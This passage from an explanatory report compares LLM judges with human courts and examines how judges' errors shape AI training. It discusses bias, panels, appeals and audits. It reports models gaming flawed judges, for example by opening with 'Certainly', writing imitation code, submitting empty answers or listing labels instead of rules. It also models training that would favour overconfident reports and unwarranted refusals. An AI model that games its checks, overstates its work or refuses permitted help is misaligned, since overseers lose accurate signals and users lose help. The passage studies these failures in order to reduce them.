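The students' average is also too noisy for anyone to match it closely. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one student's scores, the reliability of three students' average is 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or about 0.23. Even a grader who perfectly captured what the students had in common would then have a correlation of only about √0.23, or 0.48, with their average. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is not far below that limit, but Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is well below it.

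### Position, favouritism and politics

LLM judges can also have biases. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini chose the answer labelled A on 21 of the 29 questions (p = 0.024). GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance. Yagubyan interprets the preference for A as a preference for whichever answer comes first. Such a preference is a bias that always helps the same side if the order is fixed, but it becomes occasion noise if the order is random, because the same two answers can get a different verdict when they swap places.

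But Yagubyan describes A as both the first answer shown and the one GPT-4o-mini wrote, so GPT-4o-mini may have preferred A because it wrote it, not because it came first. Quality does not explain the preference, since the models gave the two sets of answers almost identical scores when they rated them separately.

To detect favouritism, researchers need judges and answers from several model families, just as Ash and colleagues needed Hindu and Muslim judges and defendants. Raina and colleagues used judges from different families but had no answers from Claude. GPT-5.5 gave GPT-5.4, from the same company, almost exactly the same scores as the students did, so there is no sign of favouritism by that measure. Claude Opus 4.7 was stricter, but without Claude answers for it to grade, we can't tell whether it is strict with all answers or only with those from other companies' models. Favouritism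 would be a bias if one model judged everything, and pattern noise if several models each favoured their own family.

The war crimes appeal included a limited test of political bias. Vuković led a nationalist party, and GPT-4o treated him no more harshly than Horvat. That is reassuring about one kind of prejudice, but GPT-4o could still have a political bias that affects how it interprets a disputed statute. The car accident case can't test for that, because neither state's law is obviously left-wing or right-wing.

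In the freedom of expression cases, GPT-5.4 tended to predict that the state had violated the applicant's rights. This could reflect a political preference for free speech over government control, or it could equally be a safe guess, since the Court found a violation in most of the cases.

### Agreement and accuracy

Asking a model the same question many times and taking the majority verdict removes much of its occasion noise. In Yagubyan's study, the majority of 11 runs matched the majority of 50 about 95% of the time. But the majority of 50 is only the model's usual opinion, and if that opinion is wrong, more runs will make the majority verdict more likely to be wrong.

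Models learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes, which would limit the benefit of using several. Three models that agree therefore provide less evidence than three independent witnesses who agree. Raina and colleagues found that the models agreed with each other more than with the students, and suspected a shared tendency of this kind.

The freedom of expression cases show that consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. The Court found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases (77%). A program that always answered "violation" would be perfectly consistent and match the Court in those 17 cases, but it would be wrong in all five where the Court accepted the restriction. GPT-5.4, which wrote a detailed assessment of every case, did no better than this program with two of its three prompts and got one more case right with the third.

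## What do a judge's errors do to the conduct being judged, and what reduces them?

A judge's mistakes affect conduct beyond the cases in which they occur. People and firms who might face a judge adjust their behaviour to the mistakes they expect. Developers also train AI systems on judges' verdicts, which makes the conduct a judge approves more common, including conduct approved by mistake.

### When firms cannot tell where the line is

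Many laws require "reasonable" behaviour, so a firm has to act without knowing exactly what a court will accept. Craswell and Calfee's much-cited *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) argues that this uncertainty can make firms either too cautious or too careless. Calfee and Craswell's working paper *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) sets out the mathematics.

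A hypothetical factory can run at low, medium or high output. Higher output earns more but does more harm to the neighbours, and a firm that loses in court must pay for all of the harm. Medium output is best for society because earnings exceed harm by $74,000, compared with $72,000 at each of the other two levels.

| Output | Earnings | Harm | Expected profit, known standard | Expected profit, slight uncertainty | Expected profit, great uncertainty |
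|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 92 | 20 | 92 | 91 | 83 |
| Medium | 104 | 30 | 104 | 89 | 89 |
| High | 112 | 40 | 72 | 74 | 90 |

Under the known standard, courts allow medium output and punish high output, so the firm chooses medium. Under slight uncertainty, the chance of losing in court is 5% at low output, 50% at medium and 95% at high. Low output is now the most profitable, because it earns 12 less than medium but cuts expected damages from 15 to 1. Under great uncertainty, the chances are 45%, 50% and 55%. Producing less then barely lowers the chance of losing, and high output is the most profitable, because it earns 8 more than medium and adds only 7 in expected damages.

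In general, a firm at the socially best level will become more cautious if

(rise in the chance of liability) × (total harm) > (chance of escaping liability) × (rise in harm)

where both rises come from a small step towards riskier conduct. Slight uncertainty makes the left side large, because a small step changes the chance of liability a great deal.

Economists often recommend raising penalties to make up for offenders who escape. If courts punish half of the firms at medium output, economists would usually advise doubling the damages. In the case of slight uncertainty, doubling them would make the problem worse by increasing the advantage of low output over medium from 2 to 16. Calfee and Craswell conclude that the right multiplier can be below one. They also find that charging firms only for the harm beyond the legal limit removes the incentive to be too cautious but leaves an incentive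 to be careless.

This is a model of firms that know the odds and care only about expected profit. Real firms may misjudge the odds or fear a lawsuit for other reasons, so the model is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

### Training an AI system on verdicts

In reinforcement learning, an AI system makes many attempts at a task, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The judge may be a person, a language model or a simple program that compares answers with an answer key. Unlike the factory's owners, the system doesn't have to predict what the judge will do, because training favours whatever has scored well.

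Suppose the judge wrongly passes a share a of bad acts and wrongly fails a share b of good ones. If some kind of conduct is good with probability p, the judge passes it at the rate

(1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

If a and b are the same for every kind of conduct, better conduct still passes more often as long as a + b is below 1. With a = b = 0.2, for example, conduct that is good 50% of the time passes 50% of the time, and conduct that is good 65% of the time passes 59% of the time, so the errors shrink the gap from 15 points to 9. If a + b equals 1, the verdicts carry no information, and above 1 the worse conduct passes more often.

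Uneven error can reverse the ranking even when a + b is well below 1. An AI agent might report on its work in either a confident style or a plain one. The judge might wrongly fail 20% of good reports in either style, but wrongly pass 40% of bad confident reports and only 10% of bad plain ones. If confident reports are good 50% of the time, they pass at a rate of 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60. If plain reports are good 65% of the time, they pass at a rate of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.555. Training would favour the confident style, even though its reports are good less often. Plain reports would have to be good more than about 71% of the time to pass more often than confident ones.

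Uneven error can also make a system over-cautious, just as slight uncertainty did to the factory. Suppose helping with a borderline request is acceptable 90% of the time and refusing is acceptable 70% of the time. Also suppose the judge wrongly fails 30% of acceptable help but only 5% of acceptable refusals, and wrongly passes 20% of unacceptable conduct of either kind. Helping then passes 65% of the time and refusing passes 72.5% of the time, so training would teach the system to refuse.

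Some of these distortions would cancel out if many judges with different blind spots shared the work, but not if one model gave every verdict.

### What happens in training experiments?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same quantity, 1 − a − b, from an analysis of a common training method, which compares several attempts at one problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They then trained a small language model to write Python code while deliberately corrupting the test results. The model improved when 1 − a − b was positive and got worse when it was negative. In their theory, as long as 1 − a − b is positive, errors slow learning but do not change where it ends up.

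In practice, the type of error also mattered. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty scoring, including this one, reports that when 1 − a − b was 0.3, the model scored 14.6 if most errors were wrongful passes and 16.0 if most were wrongful failures, compared with 20.8 without errors.

Other experiments confirm that training can work despite a lot of random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reversed every test result in some groups of attempts at the same problem. When they reversed 20% of groups, the model's score late in training was within one percentage point of its score with correct results, though the margin of error allows a loss of almost three points. Performance fell substantially when they reversed 40% or more.

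Reversing a whole group's results teaches the model the wrong lesson, but only on that occasion. At a 20% error rate, 80% of the lessons are right and 20% are wrong, which leaves a net signal of 60%, as the formula 1 − a − b predicts. Reversing single test results did more damage at the same error rate. At 10%, the model's best score was 0.854, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without errors. The formula does not account for this difference, because the average verdict is equally reliable in both cases. The training method rescales the scores within each group, so the damage depends on how the errors are distributed.

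In the simple account, a and b are also fixed, but they can change during training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using a judge that passed any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to begin their answers with it and stopped improving too early. When it was "python", they learned to write imitation code with made-up results. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 0.6% with that judge and 85.6% with an accurate one.

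The judge's initial error rate was a poor predictor of this. Suppose only 1% of wrong answers contain the word at first, so a is 0.01 and the judge looks almost perfect. If training puts the word into every answer, a rises to 1 and the verdicts no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Wrongful failures are less dangerous in this respect, because a model can learn to avoid them. When Egashira and colleagues' judge failed correct answers in a certain format, the models stopped using the format and then learned almost as well as usual.

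They planted these flaws on purpose, but ordinary judges have similar ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a language model judged answers to mathematics problems. Performance collapsed in 5 of 10 training runs, mostly because the model being trained learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted.

Two other reported results do not fit the simple account. In one study, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the model worse than it was before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. If an 81% accurate judge erred equally often in both directions, 1 − a − b would be 0.62, which should be more than enough for the model to learn. In another study, rewarding a Qwen model at random raised its mathematics score by 21.4 points, although random verdicts contain no information. The gain mostly did not appear in other model families, and researchers disagree about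 its cause. One suggestion is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model, so we shouldn't expect the same thresholds when a judge rules on whether an AI agent obeyed a policy. The danger of errors that a system can learn to trigger is more likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on the subject.

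### Panels

A panel reduces error only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If each judge's errors have variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the average of n judges' scores has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The formula is the sum of the n variances, each σ², and the n(n − 1) covariances, each ρσ², divided by n². With nine independent judges, the variance of their average is a ninth of σ². If ρ is 0.39, it is 46% of σ², the same as with about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges can't raise the equivalent number of independent judges above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

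Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families in deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

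Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same kinds of question. But this comparison favours people, because a mistake that most people share counts as the right answer.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models as judges. Each model had to pick the better answer in pairs from RewardBench, a general benchmark, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

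| Panel | Judges | Error correlation (RewardBench) | Worth in independent judges (RewardBench) | Majority correct (RewardBench) | Majority correct (PKU-SafeRLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Those three, three Gemini models and the small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

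The three leading models come from different companies, yet they shared more of their mistakes than the small models did. Mixing strong and weak models made the panel's errors more independent, but the mixed panel was slightly less accurate on RewardBench than the three strong models alone, so independence helps only if the extra judges are also good enough.

Evidence from courts gives limited support for using panels to reduce errors. Outvoted appeals judges often go along with their colleagues, so a unanimous ruling may hide disagreement. A politically mixed panel can restrain an extreme member, but the studies of party and voting don't show that mixed panels are right more often.

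Evaluators of AI conduct should therefore record each panel member's verdict before any discussion. They should also measure how often the members make the same mistakes, which requires some cases with trusted answers. A panel cannot remove a bias that all of its members share. A panel of n models costs about n times as much as one, and the benefit of adding models soon shrinks. In Kohli's data, five models provided 90% of the independence of nine.

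### Clearer rules

The evidence from courts is stronger for clearer rules. Gaps between federal judges' average sentences narrowed under binding sentencing guidelines and widened after the guidelines became advisory, though other changes may explain part of both shifts. But if a binding rule is wrong, it can lead every judge to make the same mistake.

Clarity also helps the people who have to obey. *Probabilistic Compliance* argues that lower uncertainty generally leads firms to take more compliant positions. In *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov explain that big companies may even accept a less favourable rule if it is clear, because the slight adjustments a firm can make when a standard becomes vaguer recover little of what it loses from the greater risk that the regulator will object. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial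 Uncertainty in Law* (2017), legal uncertainty harms firms when larger departures from the law are more likely to lead to enforcement.

An LLM judge's errors can show which rules need rewriting. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten required points. It wrongly credited 10.4% of the missing points but overlooked 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 points on the lists accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those five could remove up to 29% of the errors. Finding them, however, required answers that were known to be correct.

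An AI trained against a rule may learn to satisfy its wording without serving its purpose. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which a model was supposed to work out a general rule, but the checker tested only whether it had labelled the examples correctly. One model listed labels instead of giving a rule on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. Applying a grading rule more accurately does not help if the rule is wrong. In a medical study they review, a strong judge found that the trained model met more of the written criteria than the original, yet judges who ignored the criteria preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of the questions.

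### Worked precedents

A specification can include decided cases, with reasons, to show how a vague term applies to particular facts. The evidence from courts that this helps is weak. Precedent had little detectable effect on judges' votes in the war crimes experiments, and Supreme Court justices who had opposed a precedent usually kept voting against it.

Language models may make better use of precedents, since GPT-4o followed whichever one it was given in the war crimes case. Some indirect evidence also comes from training. Gupta and Joshi report that models trained on scoring guides scored 35.9 on a medical benchmark when the guides' writers had a reference answer, and 32.0 when they did not. Like a precedent, a reference answer gives a concrete example of what the standard requires.

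The main drawback is that experts have to spend time deciding the model cases and revising them when the policy changes. A mistaken precedent would also do more damage than in court, because human judges can often find a reason to set it aside, whereas a compliant model might apply it to every similar case. It would be sensible to test each new precedent on old cases before adopting it, to see which rulings change.

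### Appeal

Appeal lets a second judge correct the first. It may also make the first judge more careful, since federal trial judges with more reversals are less likely to be promoted. But the reversal rate Davidson and colleagues used counts every ruling the higher court did not fully uphold. It therefore measures disagreement between courts, and the higher court may be the one that is wrong.

AI developers already use something similar. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes "appeals" in which a small language model re-examines answers that a simple checker has rejected. Appeals are useful because such checkers reject many correct answers. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Another version raised the trained model's score by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only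 6% longer.

Reviewing only the failures, however, cannot catch wrongful passes and may add new ones. Suppose a judge has a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, and the appeal judge reverses 60% of the wrongful failures but also 10% of the correct ones. Then b falls to 0.08, while a rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. As a result, 1 − a − b rises only from 0.70 to 0.73, and wrongful passes, which a system can learn to exploit, almost double.

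When an AI's conduct is judged, the developer has a reason to appeal a failing verdict, but there may be no one with a reason to challenge a passing one. An appeal system therefore needs someone who can contest passing verdicts, such as an affected user or an independent reviewer.

### Repeated blind rulings

Judges rarely decide the same real case twice, so court evidence on this remedy is scarce. Language models can easily judge the same case many times. In Yagubyan's test, 11 runs were usually enough to settle a verdict, but the least stable questions needed 15. Each extra run costs more, so an evaluator could repeat only the important or close cases.

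Repeating a judgment cannot remove a bias that appears in every run. As Zhu points out, agreement across runs with identical wording measures only the randomness in a model's output.

An evaluator can make better use of repeated runs by changing one irrelevant detail between them, such as swapping the name of the AI system's developer or removing the part of the record that shows how badly things turned out. If the verdict changes, the irrelevant detail influenced it. Unlike the judges in the war crimes experiment, a model can rule on both versions of the same case.

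### Random assignment and audits

Random assignment has exposed many of the known differences between judges, though it doesn't make them more accurate. It is easy to adopt where a court already has several judges. Assigning AI cases at random among different evaluators would reveal lenient and harsh ones, and would stop developers from choosing the evaluator they prefer. Random assignment among copies of one model would reveal no such differences, because every copy has the same bias.

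For that reason, an evaluator that relies on one model also needs a more trusted judge to re-examine a random sample of its rulings. If 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen passes turn out to be wrong, the true share of wrong passes is probably between 3.7% and 6.4%, whether the model has issued a hundred thousand passes or ten million. Measuring 300 human judges equally well, one by one, would take 300,000 reviews. Auditing a single model therefore takes far fewer reviews than auditing a court, but it matters more, because a 5% error rate across ten million passes means 500,000 wrong ones, and many may involve the same kind of conduct.

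Random samples are poor at finding rare problems. A problem that occurs once in a thousand cases will appear, on average, only once in a sample of 1,000. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which obtaining correct answers for 20% of the training problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random. An auditor should use a random sample to estimate the error rate and a separate, targeted sample to look for suspected weaknesses.

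Audits also go out of date when the models being judged improve, even if the judge stays the same. In another study in the survey, a judge with no reference answers wrongly passed 32% of the wrong answers from weak models but 83% of those from stronger ones.

If an AI system is still learning from a judge's verdicts, occasional checks may not be enough to stop it from learning the judge's errors. Egashira and colleagues replaced their flawed judge with a perfect one at regular intervals. According to Gupta and Joshi, doing this at every tenth training step was enough for models that would otherwise have stopped improving too early. Preventing a collapse required the perfect judge at every second step, and even then the models kept producing the word that the flawed judge rewarded.
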